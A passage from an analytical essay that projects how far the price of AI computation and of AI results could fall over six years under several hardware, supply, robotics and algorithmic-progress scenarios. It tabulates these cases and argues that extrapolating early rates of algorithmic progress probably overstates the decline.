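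- **Slow hardware:** price-performance grows only 20% a year.
- **Persistent shortage:** chips improve by 49% a year, but supply stays so tight that the mark-up doubles.
- **Robots from 2030:** robots halve the cost of production by the end of 2032, and every supplier keeps the same percentage margin.

The table also includes a version in which algorithms start at 3× a year but slow down as they approach *GATE*'s limit of 10,000. Their total gain is then about 110-fold:

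| Case | Price of an operation falls | Price of a result, algorithms slowing | Price of a result, 3× a year | Price of a result, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 11× | 1,200× | 8,000× | 510,000× |
| Slow hardware | 3× | 330× | 2,200× | 140,000× |
| Persistent shortage | 5.5× | 610× | 4,000× | 255,000× |
| Robots from 2030 | 22× | 2,400× | 16,000× | 1,000,000× |

The robot case is optimistic. A fab that robots start building in 2030 would produce few chips before 2032, and the high interest rates of a robot boom could cancel much of the saving. The case also assumes that margins shrink in dollars. If Nvidia kept its present dollar margin, halving the production cost would make a B200 only 9% cheaper, and the price of an operation would fall 12-fold instead of 22-fold. An end to the shortage could lower prices as much as the robots do in the table. If the mark-up halved, the figures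 in the first row would double.

The algorithmic rate adds the most uncertainty to the total. A given percentage change in either yearly rate has the same effect, but we know the hardware rate much more precisely. Epoch AI's 90% interval for hardware, 36% to 66% a year, compounds to between 6-fold and 21-fold. The 95% interval for algorithms in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, 1.8× to 5.3× a year, compounds to between 34-fold and 22,000-fold. Using 6× a year for algorithms instead of 3× changes the total by a factor of 64, while the best and worst hardware cases in the table differ by a factor of seven.

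### Why six years of compounding may be unsafe

Researchers have tracked the price of a fixed level of AI performance for only about three years, and that price falls much more slowly once a capability is no longer new. Applying the early rate to a particular score for six years will probably overestimate the fall. New capabilities will keep appearing and getting cheaper quickly, but each starts at a high price.

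Algorithmic progress may also slow when growth in compute does, because researchers need chips to test new methods at full scale. In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, one reader guesses that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years. If gains run at 3× a year until the end of 2029 and at half that speed (1.7× a year) afterwards, the total gain over six years is 140-fold, compared with 729-fold at a steady 3× a year.

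Better algorithms can also remove only so much computation. GPT-5.6 Luna answers a doctoral-level science question for about $0.0004, which pays for at most 5 × 10^14 operations on an H100 at $2.95 an hour. If the question and answer together take 200 tokens, and each token takes two operations per weight, a 729-fold saving would leave enough computation for a model that uses 1.7 billion weights per token. That is small, but perhaps possible. A 46,656-fold saving, the result of six years at 6× a year, would leave enough for 26 million weights, fewer than in the largest of the small test models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. A model could store more knowledge in weights that it rarely uses, or look facts up, but it would still have to reason about them with very little computation. So 6× a year may fairly describe recent progress, but it is hard to see how that rate could continue for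 six years on the same task.
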